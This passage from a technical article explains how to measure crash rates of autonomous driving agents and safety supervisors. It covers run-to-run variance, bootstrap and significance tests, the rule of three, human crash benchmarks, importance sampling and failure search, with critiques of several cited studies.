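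The formula needs an extra term if every agent drives the same test episodes. If those episodes happen to be difficult, they raise the crash rate of every run, and adding runs does not remove that error. Comparing two methods on the same episodes is still sensible, because much of the error cancels in the difference between their crash rates.

A shared supervisor causes a similar problem. Suppose differences between agents and differences between supervisors each make the crash rate vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. Ignoring the variation between episodes, ten agents that each have a separately trained supervisor give a standard error of 2.2 points. If all ten share one supervisor, the standard error is 5.2 points. An estimate based on the spread of the ten results would be only 1.6 points, because an unusually good or bad supervisor shifts them all in the same direction.

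Variance between training runs matters when evaluating a method, for example to find out whether a certain way of training supervisors reduces crashes. To test one finished system whose weights will not change, evaluators need more episodes rather than more training runs, but the result applies only until someone retrains the system.

### A claim of anticipation from five runs

In two 2026 papers, Samuel Tetteh and Cody Fleming of Iowa State University tested whether a vision-language model could make driving agents safer. The second paper contradicts the main claim of the first. The model, CLIP, scores how well a picture matches a sentence, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". It was "frozen", meaning its weights stayed fixed. During the agent's training, CLIP added a bonus to the reward when the picture matched descriptions of safe driving, and slightly adjusted the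 penalty for safety costs. It never intervened while the finished agent drove, so the results are not evidence about runtime supervisors.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, argued that CLIP's danger score rises several time steps before a collision, so the penalty could grow before crashes accumulated. They called this "anticipatory" safety. Their evidence was one drive in which the score rose before contact, and a comparison, with three training runs per version, in which the penalty grew faster with the CLIP term than without it.

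The main traffic result came from MetaDrive. The baseline was PPO-Lagrangian, a constrained learner, with a safety budget of 25 cost points per episode. An episode counted as a "catastrophe" if its cost exceeded 100 points. The catastrophe rate differs from a crash rate because episodes continued after collisions, and a brief collision could add much less than 100 points. In the medium setting, the catastrophe rate fell from 41% to 26%, with a 95% interval of −26 to −5 percentage points for the difference.

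Each of those rates came from five training runs with 20 episodes each. To obtain the interval, the researchers used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results. They drew individual episodes, as if all 100 were independent. A seed-level bootstrap draws whole training runs instead:

1. List the catastrophe rate of every run, separately for each method.
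2. For each method, draw as many runs as there were originally. The same run may come up more than once.
3. Average the drawn rates and subtract one method's average from the other's.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

The five baseline runs had catastrophe rates of 25%, 45%, 60%, 60% and 15%, and the five runs with CLIP had 15%, 25%, 40%, 15% and 35%. The average was 15 points lower with CLIP, but that difference could easily be due to chance variation between runs. Resampling the runs gives an interval of about −33 to +3 points for the difference, which is probably too narrow because a bootstrap from five values tends to understate the uncertainty. A calculation with the t-distribution, which allows for small samples, gives about −40 to +10.

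Tetteh and Fleming found no clear benefit in the easy and hard settings, and suggested that only the medium setting gave enough warning of a collision. In easy traffic, they thought, the camera rarely showed a collision coming. In hard traffic, they thought other vehicles came into view too late to avoid, and that in some runs the penalty settled at an unsuitable level.

### The larger repeat

The second paper, *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL*, reports new training runs, with ten per method in the hard setting and 50 test episodes per run. It also uses the seed-level bootstrap. The pattern across the three settings changed completely.

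| Setting | First paper: baseline → CLIP | Second paper: baseline → CLIP | Runs per method (first, second) | 95% interval for the second difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% → 35% | 14.0% → 32.7% | 3, 3 | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| Medium | 41% → 26% | 26.0% → 28.0% | 5, 5 | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Hard | 33% → 31% | 31.6% → 19.4% | 5, 10 | −21.8 to −3.2 |

The benefit disappeared in the medium setting and appeared in the hard one, although the first paper had explained why there should be none there. In the medium setting, the new baseline had the same 26% catastrophe rate that the first paper had treated as a success for CLIP. The catastrophe rate of the baseline run with seed 789 fell from 60% to 6%. The papers also differ in their reported training settings and in how they handled traffic during tests, so variation between training runs may not explain the whole change.

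In the easy setting, all three runs with CLIP were worse than the baseline runs with the same seeds. The interval excludes zero, but three runs per method are too few to establish harm. An exact permutation test calculates how often randomly relabelling the six runs would produce a difference at least as large. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the one-sided p-value cannot be lower than 0.05, and even a very large difference could not pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

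Tetteh and Fleming also corrected an error about the test roads. In both papers, all the test scenarios came from the training pool, although the first paper describes them as "held-out", meaning that the agents had not trained on them. MetaDrive divides the requested scenario number by the size of its training pool and uses the remainder, so with a pool of 10,000, scenario 10,000 becomes scenario 0.

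### No sign of anticipation

Tetteh and Fleming tested anticipation directly by recording 360 race-car drives and checking whether CLIP's scores were higher in the 1 to 40 time steps before contact. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a random moment shortly before contact has a higher score than a random moment with no contact ahead, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. All 96 values, covering four CLIP signals at several time horizons, were between 0.149 and 0.497. Using only how far the drive had progressed gave 0.512 to 0.614. They did not repeat this test in MetaDrive.

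CLIP's effect on the penalty was also negligible. Over 8,572 epochs from 189 training runs, the CLIP term never exceeded 0.005, while the ordinary term, the gap between the safety cost and its budget, had a median size of 15.2. Recalculating each run's penalty without CLIP changed it by at most 0.00036. A term this small could not have caused the visibly faster growth of the penalty that the first paper attributed "solely" to it. The paper reasoned that the two versions of the training were otherwise identical, but runs with the same settings still differ.

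The improvement in the hard setting must therefore come from something else, such as the reward bonus or chance. Part of it may come from cars that barely moved. Agents trained with CLIP had no safety cost and a return (total reward) below 20 in 28.6% of drives, compared with 5.2% for the baseline. These nearly stationary drives came mainly from two of the ten runs. The average return improved from −653 to −468, but this is not independent evidence of better driving, because return and safety cost were almost perfectly negatively correlated across runs (−0.995).

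### Training the same configuration again

Tetteh and Fleming accidentally measured how much results vary between training runs with the same configuration. They had trained another batch of MetaDrive agents to test a new setting for CLIP, then discovered that the setting had never taken effect, so the second batch exactly repeated the first configuration.

| Setting | First batch | Second batch | Difference (points) |
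|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32.7% (3 runs) | 25.2% (5 runs) | −7.5 |
| Medium | 28.0% (5 runs) | 21.2% (5 runs) | −6.8 |
| Hard | 19.4% (10 runs) | 27.6% (5 runs) | +8.2 |

The two hard-setting batches differed by 11.5 points on the four seeds they shared, nearly the size of the 12.2-point improvement over the baseline. Individual runs in these batches had catastrophe rates from 0% to 48%.

Differences of this size are to be expected. The researchers measured a standard deviation of 13 points between runs in the hard setting, so an average over ten runs and an average over five would typically differ by about 7 points. The second batch alone shows an improvement of 4 points over the baseline, compared with 12.2 for the first. Combining all 15 runs gives an average of 22.1% and an improvement of 9.5 points. The evidence still favours a reduction in the hard setting, but its size is very uncertain.

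### When pairing helps

Researchers often train two methods with the same seeds and compare them seed by seed. They hope that each seed will help or hurt both methods alike, so that its effect cancels in the difference. In the hard setting, nine of the ten agents trained with CLIP had a lower catastrophe rate than the baseline agent with the same seed, which looks more convincing than the averages alone.

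Yet pairing the runs by seed made this comparison less precise. Calculated from the per-seed results, the standard error of the 12.2-point improvement is 5.0 points without pairing and 5.7 with it. Seed 789 gave the best baseline agent, at 14%, but the worst agent with CLIP, at 40%. The paired 95% interval for the difference runs from about −25 to +1 points. The two methods send their agents into different situations almost from the start, so even with a shared seed, chance soon stops affecting both runs in the same way.

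Pairing is much more useful for a supervisor that acts only at runtime, because researchers can test each trained agent with the supervisor off and then on. Suppose five agents crash in 5%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 15% of episodes without the supervisor, and in 3%, 5%, 6%, 7% and 9% respectively with it. The average falls from 10% to 6%. If the two sets of results came from separate groups of agents, the standard error of that 4-point fall would be 2.0 points. With pairing, it is 0.7 points, because comparing each agent with itself removes most of the variation between agents. Researchers still need to test several agents, and also several supervisors if the claim is about how to train supervisors.

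### A significance test over 1,000 scenarios

Even a test with many scenarios can provide little information about training. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) studies a learned model that predicts how many time steps remain before the vehicle collides or leaves the road. The agent receives this prediction as an extra input. The model does not block or replace any action, so it is not a runtime supervisor.

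The researchers added the predictor to five constrained learners and trained every version with four seeds. They tested each learner with and without the predictor on the same 1,000 scenarios from Waymo's recorded drives, and on 1,000 from nuPlan, another collection of real drives. Each time step in which the car collided or was off the road added 2 points to the safety cost. An asterisk marks a difference that they found statistically significant.

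| Learner | Waymo: average cost without → with predictor | nuPlan: average cost without → with predictor |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52* | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54* | 1.57 → 1.15* |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 2.49 → 5.17* |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60* | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25* | 3.24 → 2.75* |

They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes the difference between two results in each scenario, ranks the differences by size, and compares the ranks of the positive differences with those of the negative ones. Because the test uses ranks rather than averages, the small change for P3O on nuPlan can be significant when the much larger one for CPO is not.

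The 1,000 pairs are scenarios, not training runs, so a significant result supports the conclusion that the tested agents differ on scenarios like these. It does not show that adding the predictor would produce safer agents in new training runs. Even two agents trained with the same method could easily differ significantly. Suppose one crashes in 100 of the scenarios and the other in 150, and both crash in 70 of the same ones. Then there are 30 scenarios where only the first crashes and 80 where only the second does. If the agents were equally safe, a split that uneven would arise by chance in only about two of every million tests. The result would be correct that one agent is better, but the difference would be due only to the training seed.

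Keswani and Bhattacharyya do not explain how they used the four seeds in the test. Most of their success rates have the spread of single yes-or-no outcomes, which suggests that they did not average each scenario's result over four agents. Their effect sizes are also hard to interpret. For PPO-Lagrangian on Waymo, success rose from 81% to 90%, and they report an effect size of 0.85, where 0.5 counts as large. The paper's formula gives at most about 0.30 for a 9-point rise across 1,000 pairs of yes-or-no outcomes.

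The researchers conclude that the predictor's benefit depends on the learner and the dataset. Costs fell for four of the five learners on Waymo but rose for two on nuPlan. This pattern may reflect real differences between learners and datasets, but variation between runs could also produce it. The researchers also did not correct for running many tests, because they treated each learner as a separate question. They could distinguish the two explanations by reporting the average cost for each seed and comparing those averages, preferably with more than four runs.

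### Choosing which checkpoint to report

An agent's behaviour also fluctuates during a single run, so the result depends on when the researchers stop training or which checkpoint (saved version) they test. In Tetteh and Fleming's race-car experiments, one PPO-Lagrangian baseline had an average safety cost of 20.9 in the last epoch of training, which is within the budget of 25, but its average over the last ten epochs was 41.4, well over the budget. The choice between these two measures also affected the significance tests. Six of eight comparisons reached the lowest possible p-value with the ten-epoch average, but only three did with the last epoch alone.

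Picking the best checkpoint after seeing the test results makes the problem worse. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true crash rate of 10%, and each drives 100 test episodes. Their measured rates will have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and the lowest will typically be 5% or 6%. A paper that reported only that checkpoint would make the crash rate look about half its true value. Choosing the best training run has the same effect. The true crash rate also differs between runs, so the chosen agent may be better than the method usually produces.

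It is reasonable for researchers to select a good agent if they aim to use it, but they should choose it on one set of episodes and measure its crash rate on another. To compare methods, they should fix the checkpoint rule in advance and report every run. Behl and colleagues retested the published CILRS model, which was the best its developers had trained, and it completed 31% of drives in dense traffic. The five versions that Behl and colleagues trained themselves averaged 5.6%. Different training data may explain some of that gap, since the original recordings were not available.

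Leaving out a run can be legitimate if the reason is unrelated to its score. One race-car run had saved only its untrained starting policy, which had an average cost of 308, compared with 27 and 16 for the other two runs of that method. Including it would have raised the method's catastrophe rate from 6.0% to 20.7%. Tetteh and Fleming excluded the run from the comparison but still listed its results, so readers can check the effect of leaving it out.

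### How many runs are enough

Two papers shaped current practice, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises both. Henderson and colleagues showed in 2018 that changing only the random seed can make one algorithm's results look like those of different algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that comparing only the averages of five runs on a set of Atari games gave false positives more than half of the time. This happens because one of two equally good methods will still have the better average, and about half of the time it will be the new one.

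Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting intervals that reflect the variation between runs, and using the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. This makes comparisons more stable, but it suits game scores better than crash rates. For the ten baseline runs in the hard MetaDrive setting, it lowers the average catastrophe rate from 31.6% to about 29% and discards the run with a rate of 60%. A safety engineer would want to know about that run, and one extra table listing the result of every run would include it.

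Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number of runs from the size of the effect that researchers hope to detect. A standard approximation for comparing two methods is

$$S\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $S$ is the number of runs per method, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured rates between runs, and $\delta$ is the true difference. It gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. In the earlier example, with a 10% crash rate and 100 episodes per run, the measured rates would have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would take about 22 runs per method, and a fall to 8% would take about 135. Colas and colleagues warn that such calculations can be inaccurate when the data do not meet the assumptions of the test, as happens when crashes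 are so rare that most runs record none.

In the hard MetaDrive setting, the rates varied by about 11 points between runs, so detecting a 5-point improvement would take about 80 runs per method. Each run took roughly five hours on one graphics processor, so comparing two methods would take about 840 hours. Tetteh and Fleming used 4,222 hours in total, but spread them over many methods with only a few runs each. They would have answered the main question better by making fewer comparisons with more runs.

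Ranking several methods reliably is harder still. *Position* (2024) concludes that finding the best algorithm can require hundreds to thousands of seeds for every combination of algorithm and environment. Instead, it recommends experiments that test a specific explanation of an algorithm's behaviour. The check on CLIP's scores before contact was an experiment of this kind, and it showed more clearly than the catastrophe rates could whether CLIP anticipated contact in the race-car task.

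## Measuring failures that are rare

Researchers can test a finished system without further training runs, but they need to observe crashes, which are rare with a good supervisor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halved crash rate at the 5% significance level, they need about 430 episodes for each system if the rate falls from 10% of episodes to 5%, and about 47,000 if it falls from 0.1% to 0.05%.

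### No crashes in 1,000 episodes

A test without a single crash does not show that the crash rate is zero. If each episode independently ends in a crash with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ episodes in a row without one is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

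Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 episodes without a crash, the upper bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. An agent that crashes in three of every 1,000 drives would complete such a test without a crash about one time in 20. Kuutti and colleagues' full network had no collisions in 120 drives, which is compatible with a collision rate of up to 2.5%, or one drive in 40. The bound rises to about 4.7/$n$ with one crash and about 6.3/$n$ with two.

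The episodes must be independent. A test that repeats 50 routes 20 times each has 1,000 episodes, but if the repeats of a route nearly always end the same way, the test gives little more information than 50 independent episodes would. The upper bound is then closer to 6% than to 0.3%. The bound also applies only to the mix of situations in the test.

### Human crash rates and the miles needed to match them

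Human drivers crash far less often than a test of 1,000 episodes can detect. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, reports 6.18 million police-recorded crashes over 3,294 billion miles (5.3 trillion km). The US National Safety Council lists about 10.9 million vehicles in these crashes, since many involve more than one. A vehicle was therefore in a police-reported crash about 2.1 times per million kilometres, or once every 480,000 km.

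If each of the 1,000 crash-free episodes was 1 km long, the upper bound is three crashes per 1,000 km, about 1,450 times the human rate. Lowering the bound to the human rate would take about 1.45 million km without a crash.

The two rates also count different things. A simulator records every contact, but people do not report every crash to the police. Waymo cites an official estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries go unreported. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) faced this mismatch when it compared driverless taxis with human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that its researchers removed duplicate records and incidents in which, for example, the automation was off, then judged whether each remaining crash was serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported it. TechSpot's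 *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 4.06 crashes per million miles for human drivers and 1.28 for Waymo. Simulated crashes would need similar filtering before a comparison with police data.

Deaths are much rarer than crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the US rates for 2013 to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety by test driving alone.

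| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Detect a rate 20% below the human rate, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

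The first row is the rule of three applied to miles, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. In the second row, the precision depends only on how many failures occur. The number needed for a relative error of $\delta$ is

$$x=\left(\frac{1.96}{\delta}\right)^2$$

which is 96 failures for $\delta$ = 0.2. Dividing 96 by the death rate gives 8.8 billion miles. The third row uses

$$n=\lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2$$

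where $\lambda_0$ is the human rate and $\lambda_1$ the lower rate of the driverless cars. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years for the 275 million miles, 400 years for the 8.8 billion and more than 500 for the 11 billion.

The death rate has hardly changed since then. It was 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). Driverless fleets, however, have grown much larger. Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026 and reports 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries than its human benchmark, a 94% reduction. That difference is large enough to measure, but deaths are still too rare. At the 2025 rate, that distance would produce only 2.4 deaths on average, so a fleet exactly as safe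 as the average driver would have about a 9% chance of causing none.

Simulated miles are cheaper, but the number of failures needed stays the same. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) took 26 hours to run 2,000 simulated drives with the planning software of a commercial driverless truck, or about 47 seconds per drive. At that speed, estimating a crash rate of one in a million drives to within 20% would take 96 million drives and 144 years on one machine. Many machines could share the work, but it would cost about $1.5 million in total at the hourly price listed in the paper. A large company could afford that once, but could hardly repeat it after every software update.

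### Accelerated evaluation

Most simulated driving is uneventful, so researchers can save time by making dangerous situations more common and correcting for this afterwards. The general technique is importance sampling. For driving tests, researchers often call it accelerated evaluation, and it has four steps:

1. Describe natural traffic with a probability distribution $p(x)$, where $x$ stands for everything that varies between drives, such as the speeds, gaps and habits of other drivers.
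2. Choose a second distribution, $q(x)$, in which dangerous traffic is more common.
3. Simulate $N$ drives with traffic drawn from $q$, and record $I(x_i)=1$ if drive $i$ ends in a crash and 0 if it does not.
4. Multiply each crash by a weight, the ratio of its natural probability to its sampled probability, and average over all drives.

The estimate of the natural crash rate is

$$\hat r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

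Suppose that in natural traffic another car cuts in sharply in one drive out of 1,000, and that the agent crashes in 10% of those drives and in no others. Its true crash rate is one in 10,000. A plain test of 1,000 drives would most likely record no crash at all. The researchers instead make cut-ins occur in half of the drives, so each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 1,000 drives, they would expect 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes:

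$$\hat r=\frac{50\times0.002}{1{,}000}=0.0001$$

The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. A plain test would need around 526,000 drives to be as precise.

### Wrong traffic models and huge weights

The weights are accurate only if the model of natural traffic is accurate. If sharp cut-ins really occur in one drive out of 200, the true crash rate in the example is five times the estimate. Nothing in the test results would show the mistake, and the standard error would be just as small.

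The method can also fail when the traffic model is correct. Suppose the agent also crashes in one out of every 5,000 drives without a cut-in, perhaps because it misjudges a bend. Its true crash rate is then 0.0003, and most of its crashes happen without a cut-in. But the test includes only 500 such drives, and a crash in one of them has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. The estimate is still correct on average, but almost every individual test gets it badly wrong. In roughly nine tests out of ten, no crash occurs in these drives and the estimate is 0.0001, a third of the true rate. In most of the others, one occurs and raises the estimate to 0.0021, seven times the true rate.

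*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls it "under-coverage" when the sampling distribution gives too little probability to failures that matter under the original distribution. If the sampling distribution leaves out a type of failure altogether, the estimate will be too low however many drives the researchers run.

A large number of crashes is therefore no guarantee of precision. The effective sample size shows how many equally weighted crashes would be as informative as the ones in the test:

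$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of crash $i$. For 50 crashes with a weight of 0.002 and one with a weight of 2, it is 1.1. The 51 crashes are worth about as much as one.

Very unequal weights are common in realistic traffic because the weight of a drive is the product of the ratios for all the settings that vary independently. Ten surrounding cars with six random settings each give 60 ratios. If each ratio is 0.9, the weight is about 0.002, and if each is 1.1, it is about 300.

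A supervisor makes it harder to choose a good sampling distribution. Researchers may build one around the situations in which the agent crashes without the supervisor, but the supervisor prevents some of these crashes. The crashes that remain may come from situations that this distribution rarely produces, and they would then have large weights. This can make the estimate for the supervised agent much less reliable than the estimate for the agent alone, even though both come from the same simulated traffic.

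Recent methods try to cover all the failures from the start. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) addresses failures that form separate groups, where a simple sampling distribution wastes many samples on the harmless cases in between. It uses a normalizing flow, a reversible neural network that maps a simple distribution to a complicated one, and searches for failures in the simple distribution's space. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) combines several simple distributions in a way that remains practical when very many quantities vary. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee on sampling error that holds for a finite number of samples. Such a guarantee does not cover errors in the traffic model.

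### An adaptive safeguard on a simulated highway

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, used accelerated evaluation to compare supervisors on a three-lane highway. They built their own supervisor by reinforcement learning, but the drivers it supervised were two conventional models. The Gipps model is a formula that keeps a safe gap and stays in its lane, while the "human-like" model also changes lanes. The supervisor makes a new decision at every step by simulated trial and error, without a trained neural network.

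Every 0.75 seconds, the supervisor simulates 1,200 possible futures of up to 12 steps, or nine seconds. Each step without a collision earns five points, with later steps counting slightly less. The search first evaluates leaving the driving model in control. If that looks risky, it tries alternatives such as hard braking, coasting or a lane change. The supervisor intervenes when an alternative scores more than one point above the driving model's own action. To limit interventions further, it may act only when the gap ahead is shorter than the distance required by responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a rule that assumes the car in front may brake as hard as it can at any moment.

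Cao and colleagues compared this adaptive safeguard with two hand-written ones. The RSS safeguard brakes hard whenever the gap is too short. The reachable-set safeguard can also change lanes, and makes worst-case assumptions about what nearby vehicles could do. Each combination drove 15,000 rounds of up to 30 seconds, with the same starting traffic for both supervisors in a pair. The other drivers were extremely aggressive, aiming to follow 0.3 to 0.5 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 1.5 seconds for the human-like model under test.

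| Driving model and available manoeuvres | Supervisor | Collisions | Distance (km) | Interventions per 1,000 km | Collisions per million km, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps, braking only | RSS | 61 | 7,192.6 | 92.6 | 8.0 |
| Gipps, braking only | Adaptive | 54 | 7,205.7 | 58.3 | 4.8 |
| Gipps, braking and lane changes | Reachable set | 66 | 7,194.0 | 96.3 | 4.1 |
| Gipps, braking and lane changes | Adaptive | 43 | 7,216.5 | 51.0 | 2.4 |
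| Human-like, braking and lane changes | Reachable set | 106 | 7,342.0 | 167.7 | 2.2 |
| Human-like, braking and lane changes | Adaptive | 78 | 7,366.8 | 80.5 | 1.4 |

The adaptive safeguard had fewer collisions in all three pairs, although it intervened much less often and the cars drove about 5% faster. When it could change lanes, it also avoided most of the hard braking. With the Gipps model, hard brakes fell from 687 to 28.

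The paper wrongly gives the collision rate of the reachable-set safeguard with the Gipps model as 8.2 per 1,000 km. It should be 9.2, since there were 66 collisions over 7,194 km. The paper's text also reports a reduction of 34.8%, which matches a fall from 9.2 to 6.0, whereas a fall from 8.2 to 6.0 would be only 27%. The travel times are also odd. The paper lists 127.9 hours of driving for the same supervisor, but 15,000 rounds of at most 30 seconds cannot last longer than 125 hours.

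The two supervisors were tested over almost equal distances, so if they were equally safe, each of the 109 collisions would be equally likely under either. A split at least as uneven as 43 to 66 would then occur about 3.5% of the time. The 95% interval for the reduction in collisions runs from about 5% to 56%. For the human-like model, the corresponding probability is just under 5%, and for the Gipps model with braking only it is 58%, so that difference could easily be chance. The three pairs together have 175 collisions against 233. A split this uneven or more so would occur about 0.5% of the time if the supervisors were equally safe and the pairs independent. The adaptive safeguard is probably better in this aggressive traffic, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

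Because the two supervisors in a pair faced the same starting traffic, a more sensitive test could count only the rounds in which one car crashed and the other did not. If 20 rounds ended in a crash under both supervisors, for example, the comparison would be 23 crashes against 46, and the probability would fall from 3.5% to 0.8%. Cao and colleagues do not report how many rounds ended in a crash under both.

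The advantage may also depend on the simulated drivers. The adaptive safeguard predicts other cars with the same two driver models that control them in the test, and it estimates each driver's settings as it runs. The hand-written safeguards lack this information. Every car in the experiment had a supervisor, so the results compare supervisors with each other but do not show how many crashes any of them prevented.

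### What the reweighting adds

The reweighted rates are far lower than the raw ones. For the Gipps model with lane changes, reweighting reduced the adaptive safeguard's rate from about 6,000 collisions per million kilometres to 2.4. The method is attractive because it produced 43 collisions in 7,200 km, while observing that many in natural traffic at the lower rate would take about 18 million km.

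But the difference between 4.1 and 2.4 is much less certain than the difference between 66 and 43. Cao and colleagues give no confidence intervals, weights or effective sample sizes for the reweighted rates. Multiplying each rate by the distance gives the total weight of the crashes, 0.029 for the reachable-set safeguard and 0.017 for the adaptive one, an average of about 0.0004 per crash. A single crash with nearly 30 times the average weight could account for the whole difference of 0.012, and weights can easily vary that much when many settings are random.

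The reweighting even reversed which driving model appeared safer. In aggressive traffic, the human-like model crashed more often than the Gipps model under the same kind of supervisor (78 collisions against 43 with the adaptive one). After reweighting, its rate was lower, at 1.4 collisions per million kilometres against 2.4. Cao and colleagues explain that the human-like model chooses emptier lanes, which may matter more in natural traffic. A few heavily weighted crashes under the Gipps model would produce the same reversal, and distinguishing between these explanations would require the individual weights.

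Reweighting also cannot account for drivers outside the simulator's sampling ranges. If the simulator drew following times only between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds, the test contained no ordinary drivers, who keep a longer gap. The estimate would then omit crashes involving ordinary traffic, so the reweighted rates would be too low, possibly by a large factor.

The paper's graphs show that the collision rate levels off by the end of the 15,000 rounds, which Cao and colleagues describe as convergence. A running average becomes steadier as rounds accumulate because each new round changes it less, so it can settle at the wrong value if the test has not yet produced a rare crash with a large weight.

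### Searching for failures

Some methods look for crashes without trying to estimate how often they happen. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) argues that random tests rarely expose failures, so developers overestimate the agent. The paper's tool, Indago, trains a classifier on the agent's training history to predict from the starting conditions, such as the positions of parked cars, whether the agent will fail. This classifier is a "surrogate model", a faster substitute for running the simulator. Indago changes the starting conditions step by step to raise the predicted chance of failure, then simulates only the most promising cases. In tests on parking, a self-driving car and a walking robot, it found 50% more failures than an earlier method that generated many random cases and picked the most promising.

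Developers can also retrain an agent on the failures they find. Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure (2022), in *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms*, did this with an agent that follows another car on a straight road in highway-env. "Black-box" means that the search uses only the agent's behaviour, not its internal workings. The starting speeds of both cars, the gap between them and the target speed of the car ahead define each scenario. The researchers compared five ways of choosing scenarios, each with 8,192 simulations per round, and added the results to the agent's training.

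After three rounds, the researchers tested the agents on 1,000 risky scenarios. The agent trained with a regular grid of scenarios crashed in 328 of them, the one trained with random sampling in 182, and the one trained with the best search method in 27. A simple rule-based driver crashed in none, although its average time to collision was lower than the trained agents'. The experiment is good evidence about which search method produces the most useful training scenarios, but 27 crashes in 1,000 is not a crash rate for ordinary driving, because the researchers chose the scenarios for their danger.

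The percentage of drives in which a search method causes a collision is a poor estimate of how often collisions occur under random errors, as a truck experiment by Warner and colleagues shows. In the experiment, a car cuts in ahead of the truck while errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. The truck uses a conventional planner with built-in safety overrides, not a reinforcement learning agent. With errors drawn at random, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 drives, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% on its collision rate in this test. Two search methods were then run for 300 drives each. Adaptive stress testing, which trains a reinforcement learning agent to choose harmful errors, caused a collision in 94.6% of drives. Diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far, caused a collision in 3.1%.

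These figures describe the same planner. Adaptive stress testing reached its high percentage with errors that were much less plausible, and it tended to find the same pattern of failure repeatedly. The diffusion method found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and more likely to occur. Warner and colleagues examined nine of these collisions and judged that the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four. The other five were failures of the planner, and those are the ones engineers can fix. Estimating the collision rate on the road would require the actual distribution of sensor errors, but the researchers deliberately assumed errors as large as a safety specification would allow.

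One of the methods that Dagdanov and colleagues tested, adaptive multilevel splitting, can both find failures and estimate a probability. It splits a rare event into a series of more common ones:

$$P(\text{crash})=P(A_1)\,P(A_2\mid A_1)\,P(A_3\mid A_2)\,P(\text{crash}\mid A_3)$$

$A_1$ might be a time to collision below 4 seconds, $A_2$ below 2 seconds and $A_3$ below 1 second. If each of the four probabilities in the product is 10%, the crash probability is one in 10,000, but the researchers only have to measure events that happen one time in ten. At each stage, they keep the most dangerous scenarios and generate new ones like them. The result is a natural crash rate only if the scenarios follow the natural distribution from the start. The estimate can also be far too low if some crashes happen without an earlier close call, such as when a vehicle pulls out from a hidden side road.

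## Whether failures in simulation predict failures on the road

A simulator's crash rate is measured on a simulated car in simulated traffic, and the same system may behave differently in the physical world. This difference is called the sim-to-real gap, or reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the gap can mislead engineers. If the simulator is easier than reality, real failures never appear in the test, which creates false confidence. Flaws in the simulator can also cause false alarms, so that engineers spend time on failures that would not happen on a road. The paper reviews 235 studies that measure the gap or try to narrow it, of which only 61 used more than one kind of measure, such as sensor accuracy and safety outcomes. A study that checks only whether simulated images look real cannot show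 whether the simulated crash rates are right.

The inference from fewer simulated crashes to fewer real ones rests on five premises:

1. Each kind of traffic situation is about as common in the test as on the road.
2. Other road users react to the car as real people would.
3. The simulated sensors and vehicle dynamics are close enough to the real ones.
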